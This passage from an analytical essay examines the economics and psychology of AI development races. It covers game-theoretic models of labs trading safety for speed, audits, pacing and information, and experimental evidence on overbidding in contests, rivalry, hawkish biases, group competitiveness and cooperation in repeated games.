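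| | Each lab ignores the danger to the others | Each lab counts all the danger it creates |
|---|---|---|
| The prize favours early arrival | 75%, 18 months | 33%, 37 months |
| The prize ignores arrival dates | 12%, 55 months | 6%, 69 months |

As in the table for Armstrong's teams, the share of the reduction due to each change depends on which change comes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction from both changes. If the labs first count all the danger they create, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total. The effects multiply because a lab that counts only a third of the danger from its speed will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its odds of winning.

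Gan averages the two orders of removal and gets 65% for the contest. This treats the causes evenly, but the result still depends on the scenario. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when the contest is removed first, 20% when it is removed second and 44% on average. Which force is bigger therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

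### Which of these numbers are assumptions

Most of Gan's inputs are judgements. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example gives a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict safety rules, which Gan uses to work out how much safety research achieves. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, that computing power doubles every six months and that the prize is half the industry's final value.

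Gan also chose the strength of the contest, rather than measuring it, so that labs in the model would spend the assumed half of their computing power on research. Gan reasons that impatience and the hazard externality can't explain such a fast race by themselves, so the contest must account for the rest. The model leaves out hostility and the desire for glory, so if real executives have these motives, this procedure would attribute their effects to the commercial prize. The model shows that a race this fast could happen without hostile people, but it can't rule out hostility in the actual race.

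The calibration also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%. In either case, labs would not choose to spend half their computing power on research, however strong the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, which would be too low. But Gan's figure should be higher than theirs, because it applies only if labs go through the takeoff at full speed.

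The 69-month figure also needs some caution. It corresponds to a research share of 0.06%, which is close to a halt, and the model includes no income from customers and no public benefit from having better AI sooner. When Gan caps the delay at 12 months, the best common rule takes 30 months and leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### Audits, pledges and open research

Audits can make labs take more care without changing their reasons to hurry. Suppose audits lead every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. In Gan's model, the labs respond to the lower danger by speeding up, and their research share rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but a common rule with the same safety share would reduce it to about 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, provides for audits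 but sets no speed limit, so Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before.

A single lab's restraint also achieves fairly little. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, when one lab slows a little, its rivals also slow if the prize is large compared with what the labs keep regardless of who wins, but speed up if it is small.

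Complete openness would work as well as a common rule in this model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all three labs together, so a lab would weigh the full danger against the full benefit of arriving earlier. Gan calls this an ideal form. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they release.

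### When expectations decide

The labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it throughout, so they can't respond when a rival speeds up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, which makes voluntary restraint much more plausible. They ask when firms that care only about profit would choose pacing, or deliberately developing AI more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up.

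In the model, safety advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm's capability exceeds the level that current safety work can handle. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 20% a year at top speed, β is 10%, safety advances at half of top speed, and the danger is constant above the safe level. If both firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5% a year without danger. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year until a disaster happens. Racing together is therefore better for both firms as long as the danger is below 5% a year, or in general below (1 − g)(α − β).

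Racing stops being an equilibrium once the danger passes a higher threshold. A firm that is ahead can keep both firms safe for a while by slowing down, even if its rival continues at top speed. By doing so, the leader gives up 10% a year in growth in the example, or (1 − g)α in general. If the danger is greater than that, the leader does better by slowing down, whatever the rival does.

| Danger from racing | What the firms do | What would suit them best |
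|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Race | Racing |
| Between 5% and 10% a year | Race or pace, depending on what each expects | Pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pace | Pacing |

In the top row, the firms would keep racing even if they could sign a binding agreement to stop, so trust between them would not help. But they count a disaster only as lost profits. People outside the firms may have much more to lose, and if so, the race is still harmful and an outsider has to restrain it.

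The middle row resembles the Stag Hunt. Both firms prefer pacing together, but a firm that slows down alone loses its lead and gains only a brief period of safety. They can sustain pacing without a regulator if each paces for as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. Because both pacing and racing are possible equilibria given the danger, the profits and the firms' preferences, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

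Even in the bottom row, pacing depends on where the firms start. If their systems are already far beyond what safety work can handle, the firms lose too much by waiting for that work to catch up, so they keep racing.

Faster safety research can change the outcome even if the firms themselves don't change. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, the thresholds in the example drop from 5% and 10% to 1% and 2%. At a danger of 3% a year, firms that would certainly have raced before now pace, because pacing means giving up so little growth.

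### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about skill makes a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a skill weight (μ) of 2, the formulas give a zero chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone's skill is public. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When all skills are public, the stronger team can be very safe if it has a big lead, but has to cut corners if its rival is close behind. Private information can be more dangerous than public information when both enmity and the weight of skill are low, but having no information is always at least as safe as either.

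This result assumes that the highest score always wins, so a tiny speed advantage can decide the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to the model. States then compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, and harder when they learn that they are close. As luck matters more, the first effect becomes relatively stronger, and making capabilities public can be safer than having each state know only its own.

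Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is difficult because firms can hide information. In their model, firms see a rival's new system only when it is released, some time after it was built. A firm can therefore race in secret, build up a lead during the delay, and keep that lead even if its rival starts racing on finding out. In their example, with a danger of 7% a year and a discount rate of 15%, firms keep pacing only if the delay is below about 4.7 years. At a danger of 5.5% a year, the limit is about one year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay. This would matter only at middling levels of danger, because firms pace despite any delay when the danger is high enough and race even without a delay when it is low enough.

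The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once. They can use what they know about a rival to decide how much safety to give up, but they can't reward restraint or punish a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can respond, so they gain less from cheating when rivals can see it. Both models may involve the same information about how good a rival's latest system is. That information is more likely to help when firms still have time to react and neither can win outright by speeding up briefly.

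Even then, faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can't restart AI development once they stop. Both may want to stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. With quick detection, a firm loses less by waiting to see the other stop, which discourages them from stopping at the same time. But a firm that stops first also gets a response sooner. When the firms have moderate trust in each other, shortening the detection delay can first eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, then restore it once detection is fast enough.

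Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational, rather than a type that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational and would have liked to stop. At intermediate levels, they may stop at once or race to the end. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Suspicion alone can keep the race going, as it did for the leaders in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

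## What individuals and groups bring to a contest

Armstrong and his colleagues had to assume a number for enmity, and Gan left out hostility and glory. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure such motives by putting people into small contests for money. The researchers can work out how much players who cared only about money would spend, so any spending beyond that must have another cause.

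### Paying too much to win

In the simplest contest, each player spends money on a chance at a prize, and nobody gets their spending back. A player's chance of winning equals that player's share of the total spent. If two players compete for $8 and each spends $2, each has an even chance and expects to come out $2 ahead. Spending $3 instead would raise one player's chance to 60%, which is worth an extra 80 cents but costs an extra dollar. Spending less would also reduce the player's expected gain, so $2 each is the equilibrium. With n players and a prize of v, each player spends v(n − 1)/n² in equilibrium.

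This is already a small harmful race. If both players had spent only a few cents each, each would still have had an even chance of winning and an expected gain of almost $4. Two people who care only about money therefore waste half the prize, without any hostility.

Real people usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments of this type, 28 of which found significant overspending. The median was 72% above the equilibrium. At that rate, the two players would spend a total of $6.88 to win $8. The structure of the contest accounts for $4 of this, and something else accounts for the other $2.88. With three or more players, a group that overspends by 72% pays more than the prize is worth, and in several of the experiments the average player did lose money.

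Some of the overspending may come from confusion. Someone who doesn't understand the rules might pick any amount they can afford, so people with more to spend would overspend more. Sheremeta tested this with four players and a prize of 120, where the equilibrium is 22.5 each. Players who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. Picking at random would give averages of 30 and 20. Both exceptions among the 30 experiments also had low spending limits. But a low limit also restrains the keenest players, and people with more money may spend it more freely. A comment on the survey, also called *Overbidding And Heterogeneous Behavior In Contest Experiments*, reanalysed the same data and found some evidence that overspending rises with players' starting money and then falls, which confusion alone would not produce.

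Players also lose little by making mistakes in these contests. A player who spends twice the equilibrium amount against three who spend the equilibrium amount can still expect to gain 3, compared with 7.5 for spending the same as the others. People would need many rounds to notice the difference, because they only see whether they won each round.

To test whether people also want to win for its own sake, Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize of zero after 30 rounds with a prize of 120. He made it clear that they would have to pay their bids and that the winner would get no money, but more than 40% still bid. Those who bid more for nothing had also tended to bid more for the real prize, though the correlation was only 0.31 (1 would be a perfect match). He concluded in *Experimental Comparison of Multi-Stage and One-Stage Contests* (2010) that winning has a value of its own. But some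 participants may have bid because an experimenter had asked them to, and others may have been confused about both the real prize and the prize of zero.

Experience only partly reduces overspending. In the experiment's two-stage elimination contest, players learned to overspend less in the first stage but not in the final.

If winning is worth w on top of the prize, equilibrium spending rises to (v + w)(n − 1)/n². To explain 72% overspending by itself, w would have to be 72% of the prize, or $5.76 in the $8 contest. Nobody knows how w changes as prizes get bigger, and experiments with small stakes can't settle it. If w stays at about $6, it is negligible in a contest worth billions, but if it stays at about 72% of the prize, it matters as much to governments and companies as to students.

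Some people also care about how much they earn compared with others. In one experiment in Sheremeta's survey, 51% of the players behaved as if they valued winning itself, and 67% as if they wanted to earn more than the rest. But people differ a lot. Women spent 25% more than men in another experiment, and people who said religion was very important in their daily lives spent 26% less than others. In a study of tournament entry, men chose to enter more often than women, although they performed no better. The people most likely to enter a contest are therefore not always the ones who spend the most in it.

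The same people can also show restraint. When two contestants can talk to each other, they usually agree to spend close to nothing. In a later survey, *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018), Sheremeta reports that most predictions about how people respond to changes in a contest hold up, though people spend more than predicted. For example, people raise their spending when the prize is bigger, and weaker players tend to give up against stronger ones.

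### Rivalry and competitive arousal

Rivals have a history with each other, unlike strangers in a laboratory. Gavin Kilduff, who studies organisations, argues that rivalry grows when similar competitors meet repeatedly and the results are close. In *Driven to Win* (2014), he studied a running club's race results and found that members ran about five seconds per kilometre faster when one of their rivals was in the race. He could not assign rivals to races at random, and running faster harmed nobody. In a harmful race, the same reaction would make the contest escalate, because each close finish would strengthen the rivalry and make the next one matter more to the competitors.

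In *When Winning Is Everything* (2008), Deepak Malhotra, Gillian Ku and Keith Murnighan describe a more temporary state, competitive arousal, in which people want to win so much that they stop considering what winning is worth. They attribute it to intense rivalry, time pressure and an audience. One of their cases is Boston Scientific's 2006 purchase of Guidant, a maker of heart devices. Johnson & Johnson had cut its offer after Guidant recalled some products, but a bidding war then drove the price to about $27 billion, more than Johnson & Johnson had offered before the recalls.

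A single case can't show that arousal set the price, since both bidders may have had good business reasons. Malhotra came closer to testing this in *The Desire to Win* (2010) by varying the emails people received after being outbid in an online auction. Wording that stressed winning led to more bids, but only when bidders faced both close rivalry and a deadline. This kind of arousal is barely a disposition, since most people may be capable of it and it takes a certain kind of contest to bring it out. An organiser could calm the bidding by allowing more time, without replacing any of the bidders.

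### Why hawks sound convincing

People can also race because they misjudge their rivals or themselves. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) reviewed the predictable errors of judgement that psychologists had documented and found that nearly all of them favour suspicion and aggression in a conflict. Kahneman and Renshon argue that when a leader hears opposite advice from a hawk and a dove, these biases make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be.

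Overconfidence can start a race between two sides that would both do better to stay out. Suppose two companies must each spend 6 to compete for a prize of 10, and each has a 50% chance of winning. On average, each would lose 1. But if each believes its chance is 80%, each expects to gain 2, so both compete. Errors of this size are common. In one study, people who had started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, when only about a third of small businesses succeed. One cause is that people forget how good their competitors are.

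The most direct evidence about conflict comes from a wargame in which people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran imaginary countries for six rounds. Most expected to do better than they did, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, though this link was statistically significant only for men. Culture also matters. In another study, Japanese participants were much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians. Expertise seems to help less than one might hope, since financial analysts making predictions in their own field were as overconfident as students. But optimism does not always favour hawks. Kahneman and Renshon accept that leaders can also be too hopeful about a negotiated peace.

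Other biases distort how each side reads the other. In a 1967 experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. They judged that the writers of pro-Castro essays liked Castro, even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side. People tend to explain what others do by their character and to overlook the pressure they are under. A government that makes this error about a rival's new weapons will see hostility where there may only be fear. Friendly acts may not correct this error. The political scientist Daniel Heradstveit interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria, and found that they attributed their adversaries' hostile acts to character and their friendly acts to circumstances.

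People also overestimate how well others can read their intentions. Dean Acheson had seen no innocent reason for the Soviet Union to fear NATO. He made a similar mistake in the Korean War, when he thought the Chinese could see that the United Nations forces advancing towards the Yalu River were no threat to them. China had warned that it would intervene, and did so with almost 800,000 troops.

Some biases make a race hard to stop. Losses hurt people more than equal gains please them. If each of two countries gives up a tenth of its weapons, and losses count double, each feels it has given up twice as much as it got. Most people also prefer a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, though the expected loss is the same. A side that is falling behind may therefore take a long shot instead of conceding. People also tend to discount a proposal because it comes from an adversary,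 which makes it harder for either side to propose a way to end the race.

But a bias that favours hawks in one situation can favour caution in another. In an experiment reviewed in Sheremeta's survey, people with a stronger aversion to losses spent less in contests, presumably because they saw the money they put in as a potential loss. Experienced traders of sports memorabilia also show little of the usual reluctance to part with what they own. No one can prove that a bias caused a particular decision, and Kahneman and Renshon offer their list of biases as hypotheses for historians to check. They accept that suspicion is sometimes justified, as it was with Hitler.

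Leaders seldom decide alone, but consulting advisers may not correct these biases. In three large experiments, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) found that groups were just as susceptible as individuals to several of them, whether the groups had a leader or decided as equals. Diverse groups did about as well as homogeneous ones.

### Groups compete harder than individuals

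In other experiments, being in a group made people more competitive. The social psychologist Chester Insko and his colleagues spent decades comparing how individuals and groups play the same games, mostly the Prisoner's Dilemma. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) combined 130 such comparisons in *Beyond the Group Mind* and found that groups generally competed more than individuals. The payoffs per person are usually the same, so money can't easily explain the difference.

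*Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) reports an experiment in which 398 British students each made one choice, to cooperate or compete. In the basic game, each side got 60 credits if both cooperated and 40 if both competed. If only one side competed, it got 80 and the other got 20. Some students believed that they were facing another individual. Others believed that they belonged to a group of about ten facing another group, and that a majority vote would decide their side's choice. They never met or spoke to the other members, so only this belief made them a group.

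The experimenters also varied how much power each side had over its own credits and over the other side's. The table gives the share of students who chose to compete.

| Position in the game | Individuals | Group members |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 43% | 69% |
| Less power over the other side's credits | 65% | 68% |
| More power over the other side's credits | 84% | 87% |
| Less power over own credits | 54% | 74% |
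| More power over own credits | 74% | 75% |

Overall, 74% of group members and 63% of individuals competed. The gap looked much larger when power was equal, but the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant, and each figure in that comparison comes from only about 40 students.

Position in the game mattered at least as much as belonging to a group. Among students playing as individuals, 84% of those with more power over the other side's credits competed, compared with 43% of those with equal power. In both positions, competing gained a student 20 credits and reduced the other side's credits by 40. The only difference was that the more powerful students had less to lose if the other side competed. Students competed more when they were safer, whereas Jervis expected vulnerable states to act first, out of fear.

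### Separating fear from greed

A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma may compete from fear of being exploited or from greed, meaning a wish to exploit the other side. Because the choice looks the same either way, the psychologist John Schopler and his colleagues separated the two motives with a game in which only one side's choices affected the outcome. That side could gain 9 by competing, which made the other side lose 30. It had no reason to fear exploitation, but groups in that position still competed more than individuals.

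The comparisons in the 2003 review also suggest that greed plays a part. The gap between groups and individuals was larger when the experimenters had the opponent always cooperate than when the opponent responded in kind. Groups took more advantage of an opponent that would not retaliate.

Fear also matters. In Wildschut and Insko's experiment, group members expected worse of the other side than individuals did and more often gave distrust as a reason for their choice. But being in a group had a larger effect on the wish to earn more than the other side, and this was the only motive that rose and fell with competition across all the conditions. The students rated their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choices.

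Groups don't always compete more than individuals. Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, used a game called Chicken, in which competing is the best choice if the other side gives way and the worst if it doesn't. Groups competed more than individuals when a clash was only moderately bad, but not when it left both sides with very little. There was also no difference in two games where both sides did best by taking turns, even though the players still saw themselves as two groups.

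Belonging to a group doesn't necessarily make people start a fight, either. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023), in *Do groups fight more?*, let 368 students in Wuhan choose between a contest like Sheremeta's and a fixed payment. The contest was worth 50 to each player in equilibrium and the payment was 52, so nobody who cared only about money should have fought. Players chose to fight 55% of the time when individuals faced individuals and 56% of the time when pairs faced pairs. In later rounds, pairs were if anything slightly less inclined to fight than individuals.

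The figure rose to 63% when partners could choose to stay together. When a pair faced a lone player, its members chose to fight 71% of the time and the lone player 42%, though the rules gave the pair no advantage. Ke and colleagues attribute this partly to a mistaken sense of strength in numbers. If that is right, a government or company may start a race because it feels bigger than its rival, even when size does not help.

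### Loyalty as a disposition and as a rule

People may compete on behalf of a group because they think it is their duty. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015), 236 female students played a Prisoner's Dilemma after talking to their opponent for a minute over a video link. Some expected to discuss their choice afterwards with two other people on their side of the room, who were either members of their group or other participants. The rest expected to leave without anyone learning their choice.

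In private, group members made competitive choices 26% of the time and individuals 17%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When players expected to explain their choices, the figures were 50% and 14%. In both cases, about half of the group members thought their own side wanted them to compete, but they acted on this belief mainly when their side would find out.

Loyalty to a group works much like an institutional incentive, because the group approves of some actions and blames people for others, and its members respond. A negotiator who must report to a party, ministry or board is in a similar position, and might agree to restraint in private but refuse it in public without being any more hostile.

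Even a considerate disposition can make competition worse. Wildschut and Insko describe earlier studies in which people especially prone to guilt competed less than others when they acted for themselves, but more when they acted for a group whose interests were on their minds. Replacing selfish representatives with conscientious ones might therefore intensify a race between groups.

### Did evolution make people rivals?

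Humans may have evolved to compete in coalitions. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), by Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, presents one version of this idea. People who make sacrifices for their group put themselves at a disadvantage. So do people who are hostile to outsiders, since fights are dangerous and hostile people miss chances to trade. In the paper's simulations of early human groups, neither trait could survive alone, but the two could spread together because hostility led to wars and groups with many self-sacrificing members won them.

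A related argument is that natural selection can favour individuals who accept a loss to keep others down, because it rewards doing better than competitors. Two players who cared only about the difference between their earnings would each spend $4 in the $8 contest, twice as much as players who cared only about their own earnings. Together they would waste the full value of the prize.

A simulation shows that a trait could have evolved under certain conditions, but those conditions may not have existed. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (2013), the anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg questioned whether war was common enough for such a trait to evolve. They examined 148 killings in 21 societies of nomadic foragers, the best living comparison for most of human history. More than half of the killings involved a lone attacker,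 and most arose from personal quarrels, family disputes, accidents or executions within a group. Recent foragers may differ from ancient ones, though, so this doesn't rule out frequent wars in the past.

De Dreu and colleagues (2023) argue that commitment to a group is more likely to result from cooperation than to cause it. People who depend on each other help each other, and come to identify with the group as they do. Depending on the circumstances, the group can then coexist peacefully with other groups, merge with them or come into conflict with them. This fits the experiments in which groups no longer competed more than individuals did once a clash brought very large losses or taking turns brought larger gains.

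### How large is the effect of dispositions?

Dispositions could account for at most the $2.88 of overspending in the $8 example, or about 42% of the two players' total spending, and less if confusion explains some of the excess. This figure also depends on the contest. If the prize is shared in proportion to spending instead of going to one winner, the equilibrium is the same, but people spend closer to it.

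Most of these studies also vary people's situation rather than the people themselves. The 11-point gap between groups and individuals measures the effect of similar students thinking of themselves as a group, not the effect of replacing them with calmer or more hostile people. There is less evidence on how individuals differ, and most of it consists of correlations, such as Sheremeta's 0.31. A student who bids for a prize worth nothing may also behave very differently as the head of a ministry, with more information, more at stake and years to decide.

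In experiments on contests, the experimenters nearly always set up the contest themselves. They chose the prize, decided that only one side could have it and gave people money to spend on winning it. The results can show how hard people race once they are in such a contest, but not how often they would create one or what they would do to get out. In the few experiments in Sheremeta's survey that offered a way out, many players took it. Some learned to pay their opponent not to compete, and others agreed to toss a coin for the prize, even when nothing bound the loser to accept the result.

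## Laboratory tests that separate the people from the rules

An experiment that weighs dispositions against rules has to measure both in the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, did part of this with a small race for money, measuring how willing each player was to gamble and varying how dangerous it was to race.

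### A race with safe and unsafe moves

Two strangers play online, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe moves it one and a half. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 unit, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6. Unsafe is therefore worth an extra 1.4 in any round, whatever the rival does. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average. (*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same kind of game to study language models.)

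Whoever is further ahead at the end gets a prize of 100 units, worth £2. Players who tie get 50 each. The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a cap, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a cap of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time faces a 30% risk. Players who tie can also suffer a setback, but losers can't.

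The table shows what a player can expect to earn if both players stick to one choice throughout. The last column gives the share of people's choices that were unsafe from the second round on.

| Cap on risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
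| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

With a 10% cap, two players who always race earn slightly more than two who never do, so this version isn't a harmful race. With the higher caps, two players who both race do much worse than two who both hold back, and if each had to stick to one choice, they would be in a Stag Hunt.

But players can also mix the two moves, and an occasional unsafe move is much more tempting than all-out racing. One unsafe move in an otherwise safe race puts a player half a step ahead of a rival who always plays safe. Over nine rounds, even with the 90% cap, that move carries only a 10% risk, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

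### What predicted unsafe choices

The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people, 44% of them from South Africa. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would be more careful under a 90% cap than under a 60% cap, and that their attitudes to risk would predict how they raced. Neither prediction held. The experimenters measured attitudes to risk by asking each person to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

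The other findings come from patterns the researchers looked for after these predictions failed. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. In the simplest version of this analysis, a 50% chance of an unsafe choice would rise to 70% after a rival's unsafe move. A player's first move also predicted later ones, but more weakly. An unsafe first move would raise a 50% chance to 57%, and the evidence for this link becomes marginal once the analysis includes the latest moves and the players' positions.

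The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is mixed. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were a step ahead made fewer unsafe choices. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis accounts for first moves, and not significant when it doesn't. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, leaders were instead estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again.

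Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that unsafe development comes more from competition than from a taste for risk, and that policy should reduce competitive pressure. They may be right, but the experiment can't establish this because every player had a rival. Unsafe pays 1.4 more per round even to a player who ignores the other, so we don't know how often people would have chosen it without a race. The researchers acknowledge that they held the competitive structure constant.

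The one rule the researchers varied had much less effect than theory predicts. In their model, people copy strategies that earn more, and when they copy reliably, unsafe play falls to almost nothing under the 90% cap. Real players chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The model fits the data best when copying is so unreliable that a strategy earning 50 units more wins a comparison only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the payoffs alone don't explain the behaviour, and something about the players also contributes, even if it's only that they found the game confusing.

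People chose Unsafe more often under the 10% cap than under the other two, and the difference was significant in a direct comparison. But the researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people behaved in the first two. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The differences between the caps were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality and other traits.

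The link with the rival's last move is also hard to interpret. If A tends to play unsafe, B may respond in kind, and A's next unsafe move will then look like a reaction to B. The preplanned analysis gives each pair its own baseline, which accounts for some of the similarity between partners. In that analysis, an unsafe move by the rival raises a 50% chance of playing unsafe to only about 57%, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance.

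Players who were behind also had a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to fear. Only winners and players who tie can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 each round without risking one. Under the 90% cap, losing on purpose can even be the better strategy. Against a rival who always races, a player who starts with Safe and then always chooses Unsafe finishes half a step behind, with about 16.6 units and no risk. Matching the rival from the start is worth 6.8. A company losing an AI race has no such protection if its own unsafe system can cause a disaster.

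The failure of one measure also does not rule out dispositions in general. A person's choice among six gambles reveals little about spite, trust or the wish to win, and Sheremeta found that many people will pay to win a prize worth nothing. First moves are informative because the players have no history yet. When two people with the same cap make different first moves, the difference must come from what they want, what they expect or how they understood the instructions. If those moves predict their later choices, they may reflect a disposition that the questionnaire missed.

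### Changing the name of the game

People's idea of a game can change while its rules stay the same. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had 48 male Stanford students play seven rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, which some were told was the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game. Advisers who lived in the students' dormitories had predicted who would cooperate. Their predictions failed to separate cooperators from defectors, but the name had a large effect, both in the first round and overall. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, gave similar results. The predictors greatly underestimated how much the name would matter.

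The name probably changed what players expected of each other, or what they thought was appropriate. It changed no rule and added no reward, so the result does not show that rules matter more than people.

A reputation is also an indirect measure of a disposition. A dormitory adviser knows who is friendly at dinner, but that may not help much in predicting how someone plays for money. The sample was also small, at 48 people. If the advisers had expected half of them to cooperate, a gap of up to about 28 percentage points between the two halves' first-round cooperation rates could easily have been due to chance. The experiment does show that people who know a player well may still be bad at guessing how that player will act in an unfamiliar contest. Confident judgements about which rival leader is aggressive call for the same caution.

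Fernández Domingos and Han told all their players that they were in a race for "technological supremacy". Grace complained that the word "race" excuses reckless speed. The experiment could have tested this by describing the same game to half of the pairs as a joint research programme.

### Payoffs against personal traits

Changes in payoffs can also have large effects, even when they don't change the best reply. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, used four games that differed only in what the players got if both cooperated. In all four, someone who cared only about money would defect. Yet cooperation rose from 23% in the game with the lowest reward to 60% in the game with the highest, and players also became more likely to expect cooperation from each other.

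Much more evidence comes from repeated games, in which the same two players keep playing each other and each round has a fixed chance δ of leading to another. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. To compare the games, they rescaled the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g, and one who cooperates against a defector loses ℓ.

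Suppose the other player cooperates until you defect and then defects for ever. If you always cooperate, you earn 1 per round for an average of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. If you defect at once, you earn 1 + g and nothing afterwards. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only when

δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

When people were playing their seventh repeated game, 49% opened by cooperating if this condition held, and 14% if it didn't.

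That still leaves half of the players defecting when cooperation could have lasted. What they stand to lose if the other side defects explains part of this. Someone who thinks the other player will either follow the strategy above or always defect should cooperate only if the chance of the first is at least

(1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ))

This is the same kind of threshold as the confidence a government needs before it holds back from building a dangerous AI system. In one experiment, δ was 87.5% and g and ℓ were both one-third, so players needed to be only about 5% confident, and 86% of them cooperated. In another, δ was 75%, g was 1 and ℓ was 8, so players needed to be 80% confident, and very few cooperated.

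Personal traits were much worse predictors of cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that risk aversion, economics training, altruism, gender, intelligence, patience or personality has a systematic effect when cooperation can be an equilibrium. When cooperation can't be an equilibrium, one study found that people who gave away more money in a separate task cooperated more. Generosity may matter most where the rules give people no selfish reason to cooperate.

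This is weaker evidence against dispositions than it looks. Some of the traits appear in only one or two studies. Experimenters can vary the rules freely (ℓ ranges from 0.11 to 8 across these papers), but they mostly work with whatever characters their students already have, and a wider range of people might have shown larger effects.

The participants also differed from each other in a lasting way. Those who cooperated in the first round of their first game were 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of later games, even after allowing for the payoffs. Their previous partner's choice made a difference of 12 points. So people seem to have a disposition that the usual tests of character don't measure. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that it may be how people react to uncertainty about others. In one experiment, the link between first and later choices disappeared once the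 analysis accounted for whether players had talked and agreed to cooperate.

### Beginners and experts

People need practice before they respond fully to the rules. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how cooperation changes as the chance of another round rises from about 10% to about 90%, with the gain from defecting on a cooperator (g) and the loss from cooperating with a defector (ℓ) both set at 0.5.

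| Game played | Cooperation with a 10% chance of another round | Cooperation with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 69% |
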